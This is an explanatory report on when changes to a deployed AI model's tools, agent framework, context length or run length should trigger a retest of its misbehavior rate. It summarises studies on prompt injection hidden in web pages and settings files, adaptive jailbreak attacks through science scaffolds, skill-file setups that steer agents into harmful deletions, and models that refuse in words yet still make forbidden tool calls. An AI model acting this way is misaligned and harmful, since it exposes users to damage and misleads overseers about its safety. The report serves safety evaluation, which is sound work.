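# When a change to a deployed AI model's tools, context, reasoning budget or agent framework should trigger a retest of its misbehavior rate

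## Why can a test result stop applying after release?

Developers test large language models before release for unwanted behavior, such as lying about finished work, leaking private information or acting without permission. They publish some of the results, which customers, regulators and the developers themselves rely on for as long as the model is in service. But each test runs the model in one setup, with particular tools, context, reasoning budget and agent framework, while people use the released model in many other setups that keep changing. A misbehavior rate that was correct for the tested setup can therefore be wrong for the product people use, so someone has to decide which changes require a retest.

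### Weights and configuration

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with text. Training determines the weights. The procedure calculates a probability for every possible next token (a fragment of text). The system then chooses one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights do not change while the model runs, and after release they normally stay the same until the developer issues a new version.

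Users interact with a model's weights through software. The software assembles the model's input text, which usually begins with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the user may never see. It may also describe tools to the model, such as a web search, a command line or an email account, and carry out an action when the model's output requests it. It limits the context length, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once, and the reasoning budget, which is the amount of computation the model may use before it answers or acts. Sampling settings control how much chance enters the choice of each token. The program that feeds in the inputs, runs the tool calls and returns the results to the model is called a scaffold, or agent harness. The model's configuration is everything around the weights that shapes its behavior in use, including all of these parts.

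A model's behavior can change drastically while its weights stay the same. Late on July 7, 2025, xAI updated code upstream of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. According to the company's statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces, the update put a set of discarded instructions back into use. It was live for 16 hours, during which Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes unprompted. xAI's engineers then tested the instructions and blamed three lines, which encouraged Grok to risk offending "people who are politically correct", to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a passage that The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* quotes, xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model".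 If the company's account of its own failure is right, a test on July 6 could have measured Grok's behavior accurately and still misdescribed the chatbot that people used on July 8.

### What a passed test establishes

An episode is one complete run of a model on one task. The misbehavior rate p(c, D) is the probability that an episode contains a specified unwanted behavior when the model runs in configuration c on a task drawn at random from a task set D. The model's weights stay constant here, and new weights would give a new function p.

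Before release, the developer picks a configuration c₀ and a task set D₀, runs a number of episodes and counts the bad ones. Suppose it runs 300 and finds none. If the true misbehavior rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean episodes would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The developer can then claim with 95% confidence that the rate p(c₀, D₀) is below 1%. People tend to shorten this to "the model misbehaves less than 1% of the time", but the test supports the claim only for c₀ and D₀.

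The claim is limited even under those conditions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behavior. The count also depends on the scoring method. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) asked models otherwise identical safety questions with and without multiple-choice options, and measured safety differed by roughly 5 to 20 percentage points. He scored the two formats by different methods, so he attributes the gap to measurement rather than to a difference in the models' underlying safety. A comparison of misbehavior rates before and after a change therefore means little unless both rates use the same definition of misbehavior and the same scorer.

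### The inference after a change

Now the developer moves to a new configuration c₁. People use the changed product for somewhat different things, so the tasks shift as well, from D₀ to D₁. The developer would like to go on relying on the old result. It may do so only if there is reason to think that

p(c₁, D₁) ≤ p(c₀, D₀) + δ

where δ is the amount of worsening that the developer, or whoever set the limit, will tolerate. The size of δ is less of a free choice than it looks. Let U be the upper bound that the original test put on p(c₀, D₀), and let L be the red line, the rate that the model must not exceed. The inequality guarantees only that the new rate lies below U + δ, so the old result still does its job only if U + δ ≤ L. A model with a tested bound of 0.3% against a red line of 1% leaves 0.7 points of room. The model in the example above, with its 300 clean episodes, leaves none against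 the same red line, and any change that might raise the rate at all puts its pass in doubt.

The total change splits into two parts:

p(c₁, D₁) − p(c₀, D₀) = [p(c₁, D₀) − p(c₀, D₀)] + [p(c₁, D₁) − p(c₁, D₀)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new configuration on the old tasks, and the second is the effect of the new tasks. A developer that reruns its old test suite after a change measures only the first, and the second can be larger. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of short tasks and 2% of long ones, and the test set contains 95% short tasks and 5% long ones, for an overall rate of about 0.2%. The developer then adds a feature that makes the product useful for long jobs, and long tasks rise to 40% of use. The overall rate rises to about 0.9%, although the model behaves exactly as before on each kind of task.

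Sometimes an argument is enough to justify believing the inequality. For example, a new color scheme in the app never reaches the model's input. Otherwise the developer needs fresh runs in c₁ or good knowledge of what similar changes have done. The most systematic attempt to build such knowledge is *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The study varied 12 features of a model's instructions and surroundings independently of each other, across 23 models and 11 simulated settings, and collected 628,653 samples. It modeled the odds of what it calls unsanctioned behavior as a baseline multiplied by one factor for each feature. A change that doubles the odds takes a rate from 1% to about 2%, from 5% to about 10%, or from 33% to 50%. If such multipliers held steady, a developer could look up the multiplier for a change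 and use it to estimate the new rate from the old one.

The results of Järviniemi and colleagues support this only in part. Some of the largest effects came from ordinary sentences that any business might write into a system prompt, such as a stated goal, or an instruction to act independently or to consult a human. Stated goals, and conflicts between the AI's goals and those of humans, raised the misbehavior rate as expected in 92% of the cases with a large effect. Threats to the AI and claims about whether anyone could read its reasoning had less consistent effects, so a developer could not safely guess even the direction. The models typically did nothing wrong in the first versions of the tests, and the researchers had to rework the settings until misbehavior appeared. They warn that the findings may not transfer to real use. The multipliers measured in these reworked settings are weak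 evidence of how a change would affect a misbehavior rate near zero.

Finding no significant difference after a change does not by itself show that the difference is small. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents in business settings, includes a check with three models in which the researchers reworded requests and system instructions, and halved or doubled the number of rounds a model could take. None of the 15 comparisons reached statistical significance, but most were too imprecise to show that the true difference was smaller than 0.05 in either direction. The inequality requires evidence that the change is at most δ.

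### Four sources of drift

Configuration drift is the growing difference, intended or not, between the tested configuration and the one in use. Its four main sources differ mostly in who knows about the change.

A developer may deliberately change its own product after release. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of its coding agent, Claude Code, from high to medium, because long reasoning made the interface look frozen. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company reversed the change on April 7 after users complained that the agent seemed less intelligent. On April 16 it added a system prompt line that limited the length of the model's messages. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality, but a broader set of evaluations, run after further complaints, found a 3% drop in one evaluation, and Anthropic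 removed the line on April 20. The complaints were about the quality of the work, not misbehavior, so they show only that such product settings can change what a model does and that a test suite can miss the effect.

Defaults or serving may also change without any announcement, sometimes because nobody knows about the change. On March 26 Anthropic shipped a change that should have deleted old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget and repeat itself. Human and automated code review and several layers of software tests missed the bug, and the engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the underlying weights were unaffected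 throughout. The Grok update was also an unannounced change, with far worse results.

A business that builds on the model can also change the system after release. A travel company, for example, might replace its simple chat window with a third-party agent framework that splits each request into pieces and sends them to several copies of the model. Gringras tested a framework of this design on multiple-choice questions and found that the splitting step dropped the answer options from most of the pieces, so the copies were working on a different question from the one he wrote. The model's developer may never learn that the travel company made the switch.

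Finally, the user can change the configuration. For example, a user might connect an assistant to their mailbox to sort email. The assistant then reads text from strangers and may be able to send replies.

These changes combine, so a model with three effort levels, four frameworks and ten sets of tools has 120 configurations. Gringras concludes that model safety requires testing in each specific configuration. He has good evidence of large differences between configurations, but developers cannot test every one when customers and users create new ones daily. They therefore need a way to decide which changes matter enough to retest.

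### Frequency and severity

The discussion so far has covered only how often a model misbehaves. The European Union's AI Act defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm, and a configuration change can raise the severity without changing the probability.

A bookkeeping assistant might, in one episode out of 1,000, invent a figure to close a gap in the accounts when it should report the gap. At first it can only write drafts, which an accountant checks. At 10,000 episodes a day there are ten invented figures, each costing perhaps $20 of the accountant's time. Then the company gives the assistant a tool for making payments. It invents figures at the same rate, but now it can send money to a supplier based on them, at an average loss of perhaps $5,000. The daily cost rises from $200 to $50,000, but a retest that only counted episodes would show no change. Averages also hide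 the worst cases. Ten small overpayments and one emptied account may cost the same in total, but only the emptied account may bankrupt the company, which is why some red lines limit how severe a behavior may be as well as how often it occurs.

Adding the payment tool affects the old result differently. Before the change, the rate of unauthorized payments was zero because the assistant had no means of paying anyone, so that rate is not evidence of how it behaves once it can pay. A model's affordances are the actions and access it has. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, lists access to tools, computing power and the level of human oversight as possible sources of risk, separate from the model's own properties. A new affordance can call for a new definition of misbehavior as well as a retest under the old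 one.

### Propensity and capability

The bookkeeping zero also shows why it matters whether a test measured a capability, which is what a system can do, or a propensity, which is what it tends to do (*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, 2026). *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models the chance of success as rising steadily with a capability. For a propensity, the chance of success is highest within a band, because both too much and too little can cause failure. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15, but a very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500, even though both can do the arithmetic.

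Configuration affects both a model's inclination to misbehave and its ability to do so. A system prompt can push a model toward caution or recklessness, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured how far prompts shifted six families of models in either direction. That study covered mild preferences, but Järviniemi and colleagues found the same kind of sensitivity in unsanctioned behavior. Tools let a model do things that it could not do with text alone, and Anthropic reports that longer reasoning generally gives better output. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. A test in a bare configuration can therefore record poor performance from a model that has the competence.

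A misbehavior rate usually reflects both propensity and capability, because for many kinds of misbehavior the model must be both inclined to misbehave and able to do so. Suppose that in c₀ a model tries to get around an access restriction in 2% of episodes and succeeds in one attempt out of 20. A test that counts only successes gives a rate of 0.1%. If better tools in c₁ raise the success rate to one attempt in two, the measured rate rises to 1% with no change in propensity. A developer that had recorded attempts separately from successes would have seen the 2% from the start, and would have known before adding the tools that the measured rate was low because most attempts failed.

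## Do new tools and agent frameworks change misbehavior rates?

Adding a tool changes both what a model can do and the text it reads, so it may change how often the model attempts an unwanted action as well as how often it succeeds. Researchers measure the total effect by keeping the weights fixed, running the same tasks in two configurations and comparing the misbehavior rates. Some experiments replace the whole agent framework, including its instructions, tools and loop, while others add only one tool. The experiments also differ in what counts as misbehavior, from a biased answer in a quiz to an email that the agent had no permission to send.

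### Three scaffolds on the same questions

Gringras gave six models from six companies 2,617 questions from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, and a sycophancy set for agreeing with whatever opinion the user has just expressed. The fourth benchmark combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which check that a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones that sound alarming. Each model answered in a direct call, with no scaffold, and then through three scaffolds:

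- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools for up to five rounds.
- A critic, in which a second copy of the model reviews the first copy's answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
- Map-reduce, in which the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each one separately and then combines the answers.

Gringras publicly registered his hypotheses, scoring rules and main analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result. He lists his departures from the plan, which include adding a sixth model, replacing a set of questions that turned out not to measure sycophancy, and switching his main statistical method. After exclusions, he had 60,112 scored answers.

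| Model | Safe answers, direct call | Change with ReAct | Change with critic | Change with map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy data) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
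| All six | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

For ReAct and the critic, the uncertainty around the pooled change stayed within ±2 percentage points, the margin Gringras had fixed in advance for calling two configurations equivalent. Map-reduce raised the rate of unsafe answers by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. A 2-point margin makes sense when a quarter of the answers are unsafe to begin with. It is too wide for a developer with a 1% limit on misbehavior, because a 2-point rise would put even a model that never misbehaved at twice that limit.

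The ReAct result is also weak evidence about agents with real tools. Gringras's version gave the models only a calculator, a scratchpad and a search over the text of the question, and they used a tool in 3,517 of 14,441 logged runs.

The critic's small average effect combines larger effects in opposite directions. It raised truthfulness by 4.1 points, but accuracy on BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. To find the cause, Gringras ran a follow-up on 300 BBQ questions, keeping the number of model calls the same and varying only the wording of the review instructions. A mild review moved no model's accuracy by more than 4 points. An aggressive instruction to look for bias lowered accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2, and the models answered "unknown" far more often when the passage contained the answer. The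 harm came from the wording of a prompt inside the scaffold, which a customer who installs a framework may never read.

### How map-reduce changes the question

Gringras logged 150 map-reduce runs to trace how the splitting step loses the answer options. The options appeared in 75 of the prompts to the splitting step, but in none of the inputs to the first worker call, 3 to the second and 5 to the third. The final call did see the options, but had to choose among them using answers to open questions.

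He then reran 200 questions with the options added to every worker's prompt. Opus 4.6 had given 189 safe answers when asked directly and 157 through map-reduce, and with the options restored it gave 186. Four of the five models tested recovered 40% to 91% of the safe answers they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered none. The added text also told the workers to take the options into account, so that instruction may explain part of the recovery.

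The size of the loss depends on how the scaffold is built, even among scaffolds called "map-reduce". In a small test on 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek V3.2, Gringras's map-reduce lowered the score by 28 points. The map-reduce chain in LangChain, a popular third-party agent framework, also passes the original question to the workers, and it lowered the score by 4 points, or two questions.

Gringras compared answers given with and without a list of options, using five models and 220 matched questions, and every call included the whole question. Without options, the models scored 4.8 points higher on BBQ, 5.7 higher on TruthfulQA and 19.6 higher on sycophancy, but 9.2 lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. One explanation he suggests is that a list of options shows the model the flattering answer, whereas in an open question the model has to come up with it. On a knowledge test the list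 may help, since a model can recognize an answer that it could not have produced. He did not test either idea, and an unknown part of the gap comes from the scoring.

The sycophancy questions also produced the sharpest disagreement between models. On the same questions, map-reduce cut the share of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 points for Opus 4.6 (from 49.0% to 32.2%) and raised it by 18.8 points for Llama 4 (from 11.0% to 29.8%), while the average over five models moved by only 0.4 points. Llama 4 started so low that it had little room to get worse. The models also differed in how often they carried the user's politics, values or stated opinion from the prompt into their sub-questions. Opus did so for about half of the items and Llama 4 for a quarter, and both gave sycophantic answers far more often on those items. Splitting the questions may therefore have removed the social pressure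 in many of Llama 4's cases and preserved it in many of Opus's. Gringras ran this analysis after seeing the results, using a simple text search to find the mentions, and does not claim that it identifies the cause.

His experiment used quiz questions, most of them multiple-choice, and he built his pipeline mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested. Leaving Opus out shrinks the map-reduce loss to 5.6 points. In the full data, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of scaffold 0.5%. The scaffold figure is small partly because the effects on different models and benchmarks cancel out, so it can understate the effect on the one model a developer ships.

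### Harmful requests to chemistry agents

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested whether scaffolds for scientific work make a model more willing to help with something dangerous. Unlike Gringras, who built his scaffolds for the experiment, they used five that other researchers had built. These scaffolds connect a model to scientific databases, software and instructions. Lee and colleagues sent 50 harmful chemistry requests from an existing benchmark to four OpenAI models, both on their own and inside each scaffold.

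In the direct condition, the model received each request three times as written, and the attack counted as a success if any answer gave harmful help. In the adaptive condition, an automated attacker adjusted each request in response to the model's earlier answers. Each cell below gives the direct result and then the adaptive one. The top row shows the bare model's rate, and the other rows show the change in percentage points when the scaffold was added.

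| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 2% / 56% | 4% / 2% | 10% / 10% | 4% / 2% |
| CACTUS | +2 / −20 | +4 / +58 | +4 / +56 | −2 / +22 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 / +20 | +4 / +58 | 0 / +32 | 0 / +24 |
| Biomni | +22 / +20 | +10 / +54 | −2 / +40 | 0 / +26 |
| STELLA | 0 / +6 | 0 / +52 | −2 / +40 | −2 / +28 |
| DrugAgent | +70 / +2 | +46 / +36 | +18 / +18 | 0 / +6 |

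With direct requests, harmful compliance rose in ten of the 20 combinations, stayed the same in six and fell in four. Each request counts for 2 percentage points, so all four falls and four of the rises were each a change of only one or two requests and could easily be chance. The other six rises are clear, and three of them came with DrugAgent, which raised GPT-5.2's rate from 2% to 72%.

The adaptive-attack results are much more uniform, with compliance rising in 19 of 20 combinations. The exception is CACTUS with GPT-5.2, whose bare rate was already 56%. GPT-5.5 in STELLA is the clearest example of the problem. It answered direct requests exactly as safely as the bare model, so it would have passed a retest that used only direct requests, but under adaptive attack its compliance rose from 2% to 54%.

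Some of the zeros may be misleading too. GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of direct requests on its own and 8.7% inside DrugAgent, though these rates are rough because the refusal detector only looked for keywords. The measured rate of harmful help did not rise, because the model's answers rarely met the judges' standard for harmful help. Lee and colleagues warn that technical errors are unlikely to remain a safeguard as models improve.

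The study is limited by its small sample of fifty requests from one field, and the researchers ran the adaptive attack only once per combination. The reported rates count any success in three attempts, so they are higher than the chance of harm in a single answer. For DrugAgent with GPT-5.2, the any-of-three rate was 72%, while the average per attempt was 50%. The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison: in one condition with reworded requests, STELLA lowered GPT-5.6-Luna's average rate by 4 points but raised its any-of-three rate by 4 points. GPT-5.5 filled all three judging roles while also being one of the models under test, and the researchers call for experts to assess whether the harmful answers were correct.

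The researchers also tried to identify which parts of a scaffold raise the adaptive success rate. Switching off STELLA's external tools or its memory, or Biomni's tools, changed the rate by at most 6 points, whereas adding the full scaffold had raised it by 26 to 54 points. The tools therefore seem to matter less than the rest of the scaffold, such as its instructions, added context and repeated calls. The researchers treat this result as exploratory, because the parts depend on one another and removing one can disrupt the others.

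### What a tool does to refusals

Other experiments, which add tools without a full scientific framework, mostly find that models refuse less often. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) compared models with and without retrieval, which lets a model look up documents before answering. Retrieval consistently lowered refusal rates, and safety instructions in the prompt only partly reversed the drop. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) made a similar comparison for models that handle images, on three safety benchmarks, and found more failures to refuse whenever the models used tools. One suggested reason is that as tool results accumulate, the harmful request becomes a smaller part of what the model is reading. Repeating the original request just before the final answer partly restored refusals, which supports that explanation.

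Dilution cannot be the whole explanation, because a tool can affect refusals before the model uses it. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), much of the change in refusal behavior appeared when the researchers only made a tool available, without any instruction to act. The models still registered internally that a request was harmful, but they applied a different threshold for refusing it. This fits the ablations of Lee and colleagues if refusals weaken because the request is presented as a job to be done, as it can be by either a list of tools or a set of instructions for a scientific assistant. None of the experiments discussed here tests that idea directly.

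A model that refuses in words may also still take the harmful action. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% of the harmful tool calls that models made came with a genuine written refusal in the same turn. A test that checks only the text would score those episodes as safe. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare what models refuse in chat with what they do when choosing an action. Chat refusals predicted tool use poorly, and in the worst cases a model's actions did not match its refusals for 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. If a developer tested only chat before release, the old refusal rate is weak evidence of how the model will behave once it has its first tool.

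The system prompt also affects how safely a model uses its tools. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six leading models in six regulated domains under three system prompts. Changing the prompt's wording shifted the rate of safe tool calls by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. Even with a prompt that stressed safety, there were 219 cases in which a model refused in text but still attempted the forbidden call.

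All of these experiments start from a harmful request, so they show how tools affect a model's resistance to misuse. They are much weaker evidence about agents that overstep while doing legitimate work for honest users.

### Swapping one agent framework for another

Developers and customers often replace one general-purpose framework with another, and the effect on misbehavior rates has no consistent direction. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on three frameworks, OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes. Each of the 128 test cases gave the agent an ordinary task and hid a malicious instruction in something it would read, such as a web page or a settings file. Each case was run three times, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the agent had carried out the hidden instruction.

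| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

Moving from OpenClaw to Hermes more than halved GLM-5.2's misbehavior rate but raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. MiniMax M3 looks safest on OpenClaw and Hermes, but GLM-5.2 looks safest on Nanobot. GLM-5.2 completed between 92.9% and 96.8% of its ordinary tasks on all three frameworks, so a company that checked only the quality of the model's work would have seen almost no difference between them.

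Experiments with ordinary office work show smaller changes, also with no consistent direction. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated email, chat, calendar and document services, on 44 tasks that include traps such as confidential files. It compared OpenClaw with the frameworks that model developers make for their own models, such as Claude Code and Codex. Switching from OpenClaw to the developer's own framework changed the rate of unsafe actions by between −1 and +10 points. One possible reason for the increases is that OpenClaw, as configured in the study, blocks all but six shell commands unless someone approves an exception.

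In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks with limits on which tools and records they could use, and logged every step to catch violations that the final answer would not reveal. One family of models was safer in its developer's own framework than in OpenClaw, but GPT-5.4 was less safe in Codex, where it also took more actions. In *Boiling the Frog* (2026), however, moving GPT-5.3 Codex into the Codex framework cut its unsafe rate from 23.1% to 3.8%, while moving Claude Haiku 4.5 into Claude Code raised its rate from 20.5% to 24.4%. GPT-5.3 Codex also made few harmless changes in the Codex framework, so some of its apparent safety gain may come from doing less.

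These experiments swap whole frameworks at once, so a customer can learn what happened when a given model moved from one framework to another, but not whether the instructions, the permissions or the number of steps caused the difference.

### Skills and personalized agents

Users of agents such as OpenClaw edit text files that hold the agent's personality, memory and list of recurring jobs. They also install skills, which are files that explain how to use an outside service. Skills can turn failed attempts into successful ones. In tests by Li and colleagues, agents without skill files made over a thousand errors by inventing commands. The same paper cites an audit that found security vulnerabilities in 26.1% of 31,132 community skills.

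A skill with no flaw of its own can still lead to harm. *CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) tested the 473 most downloaded skills from a public repository. For each skill, a model proposed harmful actions that an agent might take with it, 1,590 in total. A search program then rewrote the agent's files step by step to find a version that led to the harmful action. The changes had to look innocent, with no hidden commands or direct request for the action. All the tools were simulated. The search succeeded for 39.2% of the actions, and 75.1% of the skills had at least one success. A separate judge rated 91.8% of the successful configurations as benign.

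Changing one file was enough for 8.3% of the actions, and most successes took changes to two or three files. In 68.7% of the successes, the search changed the list of regular jobs. Agents working through that list with no user present were reluctant to stop and ask for confirmation. Vague instructions were another common cause, because the agents sometimes read them in the most extreme way and deleted far more than anyone had asked for.

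The search stopped at its first success, so 39.2% is the share of harmful actions for which it found some innocent-looking configuration that produced the action once. These percentages are not misbehavior rates, and an ordinary user who edits two files at random would almost certainly face a much lower risk. The result still matters because a popular agent has many users, each with a different set of files, and no developer has tested most of those sets. Scanning the skill files does not solve this. Among the 100 most downloaded skills, VirusTotal flagged 15% and OpenClaw's own scan flagged 38%, while the search found a harmful outcome for 80%. The scanners look for malicious content inside a file, but here the harm came from combining a skill with the user's other settings.

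### Can anyone predict the effect without a test?

A company could estimate the effect of a change from its effect on another model, but this works only if odds multipliers like those of Järviniemi and colleagues hold steady from model to model. In the figures from Bai and colleagues, moving from OpenClaw to Nanobot lowered the odds of a successful attack for all four models, but the odds fell by a factor of 1.2 for MiniMax M3, 2.0 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 3.4 for Kimi K2.6 and 8.4 for GLM-5.2. If a company used MiniMax's factor to predict the effect of moving GLM-5.2 from Nanobot to OpenClaw, it would expect the attack success rate to rise from 12.6% to about 15%, but the measured rate on OpenClaw is 54.7%.

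Extrapolating a framework's effect from an earlier model by the same developer can also overestimate or badly underestimate the risk. With direct requests, DrugAgent added 70 points for GPT-5.2 and nothing for GPT-6-Luna. Under adaptive attack, it added 2 points for GPT-5.2 and 36 for GPT-5.5.

Performance scores are also a poor substitute for a retest. Lee and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 50 hard science questions. STELLA raised its score from 62% to 76% without changing its compliance with direct harmful requests. ChemToolAgent raised the score to 68% and compliance by 18 percentage points, while DrugAgent cut the score to 28% and raised compliance by 70 points. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol both completed 97.2% of the matched ordinary tasks in the Codex framework, but their attack success rates differed by 39.3 points. In the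 same benchmark, the choice of framework affected the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones. If that holds up, predicting misbehavior rates without a retest will get harder as models improve.

Reading a scaffold's code and prompts helps an engineer decide what to test first, but the size of the effect still has to be measured. An engineer who read the code for Gringras's map-reduce scaffold would have seen that the workers might lose the answer options, and could have expected trouble on multiple-choice questions. An engineer could also suspect a harsh review instruction, looser permissions or a job that runs unattended, and could reasonably presume that giving a chat model tools will weaken its refusals, since the evidence for that is fairly consistent. But the engineer could not have predicted from the code that map-reduce would make Llama 4 less sycophantic and Opus 4.6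 more sycophantic.

Taking access away is more predictable, because no model can use a tool it does not have. In *Mind the GAP*, a runtime control layer that enforced rules on tool calls reduced information leaks for all six models. It had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, so the lower leak rate depends on keeping the layer in place.

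## Do longer contexts, longer runs and larger reasoning budgets change misbehavior rates?

Context length, run length and reasoning budget can increase gradually without anyone editing the product, for example when a user pastes in a longer document or leaves an agent working all night. Experiments that vary one of these settings at a time mostly find that misbehavior rates don't rise or fall steadily. Some rates barely change, others change by tens of percentage points, and the direction can differ between models. This makes it hard for a developer to test two or three values and estimate the rest.

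### Longer contexts

During a long job, an agent's context fills with earlier conversation, documents and tool results, whereas developers often test refusals on short prompts. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) added filler text to otherwise unchanged tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks an agent with simulated tools to carry out harmful jobs, such as fraud or disinformation, as well as harmless ones. It used the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, so that a failure would probably come from the filler and not from the task's difficulty. The filler ran to as many as 200,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel in ordinary English, and up to 800,000 in an extra test of GPT-4.1-nano. The table gives the results for random-token filler placed after the task.

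| Model | Stated context limit | Refusals of harmful tasks | Work completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million tokens | About 5% with no filler, nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens, lower again at 800,000 | Harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, harmful tasks to about a third of their starting score |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | About 80% with no filler, far lower at 200,000 | Collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and reached zero on harmless tasks at 200,000 |
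| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Slightly lower up to 50,000, then a jump near the limit | Harmless tasks fell by 10 points, while harmful tasks rose a little up to 50,000 and then fell back |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Very high at every length up to 150,000 | Slight fall on harmful tasks |

It is uncertain how far Grok's refusal rate fell, because the paper's abstract gives about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while its results section reports that the rate halved, which would be about 40%. On either figure, a refusal rate measured on short prompts would be a poor guide to the model's behavior at that length. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose and then partly fell back, so a developer who tested it only with no filler and with 800,000 tokens would have missed the higher rate in between.

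Neither change in refusals translates directly into harm. Grok refused less often at 200,000 tokens, but by then it could not complete even the harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often, but it was also failing at harmless tasks, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. A developer who tracked only refusals would have concluded that Grok was becoming more dangerous and GPT-4.1-nano safer, when both were mainly losing the ability to do the tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1 is more worrying, even though its numbers moved least, because it stayed competent. With up to 50,000 tokens of filler, it refused slightly less often and completed slightly more of the harmful work. A newer model that stays competent at 200,000 tokens, and whose refusals fall as Grok's did, would do much more harm than its short-prompt test suggested.

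Some refusals also came only after the agent had made at least one tool call. These late refusals were a small share of the total, but the share grew with context length, especially for Grok. They are scored as refusals even though the agent may already have gathered information or changed something.

The effect of added tokens also depends on their position and content, and on the subject of the task. Performance fell more slowly for GPT-4.1-nano and Grok when the filler came before the task than when it came after, perhaps because the model then has to connect its next action to an instruction a long way back. GPT-4.1-nano completed the largest amount of harmful work when the filler was unrelated fiction, followed by encyclopedia articles on the topic, random tokens and descriptions of other tasks, in that order. Its refusals also began to rise earlier for some subjects, including financial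 fraud, than for others.

The experiment is a limited guide to deployed products. Random tokens and novels do not resemble the code and tool logs in a working agent's context. The researchers reached the models through commercial services that may add their own safety filters, and all four models date from 2025. The results are strong enough to reject the assumption that refusal rates stay constant as context grows, but developers cannot use them to predict how much another model's rate would change.

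The effect is easy to reverse for future sessions, because each one starts with a short context. Within a running session, the old text stays until the software removes it, and removing it also changes the configuration. Such trimming can go wrong, as when a bug in Claude Code kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning.

### Longer runs

An agent works in steps, and at each one the model reads its context and then writes something or takes an action. Suppose that each step carries a 0.01% chance of some unwanted action, whatever happened before. The chance that an episode of n steps contains at least one such action is

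1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

If an agent has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of misbehaving at each step, it will misbehave in about 0.5% of 50-step runs and 18% of 2,000-step runs. The model behaves no worse at any single step, but the misbehavior rate is measured per run, and the longer runs have 40 times as many steps. The agent would exceed a red line of 1% after about 100 steps. To stay below 1% in 2,000-step runs, its chance of misbehaving would have to be below about 1 in 200,000 per step.

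By the same arithmetic, a clean test on short episodes may not rule out frequent misbehavior in long runs. Suppose the 300 clean episodes in the first section's example, which put the rate below 1%, had 50 steps each. A run of 2,000 steps is as long as 40 of those episodes, and 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ is 33%, so the test doesn't rule out an agent that misbehaves in about a third of such runs.

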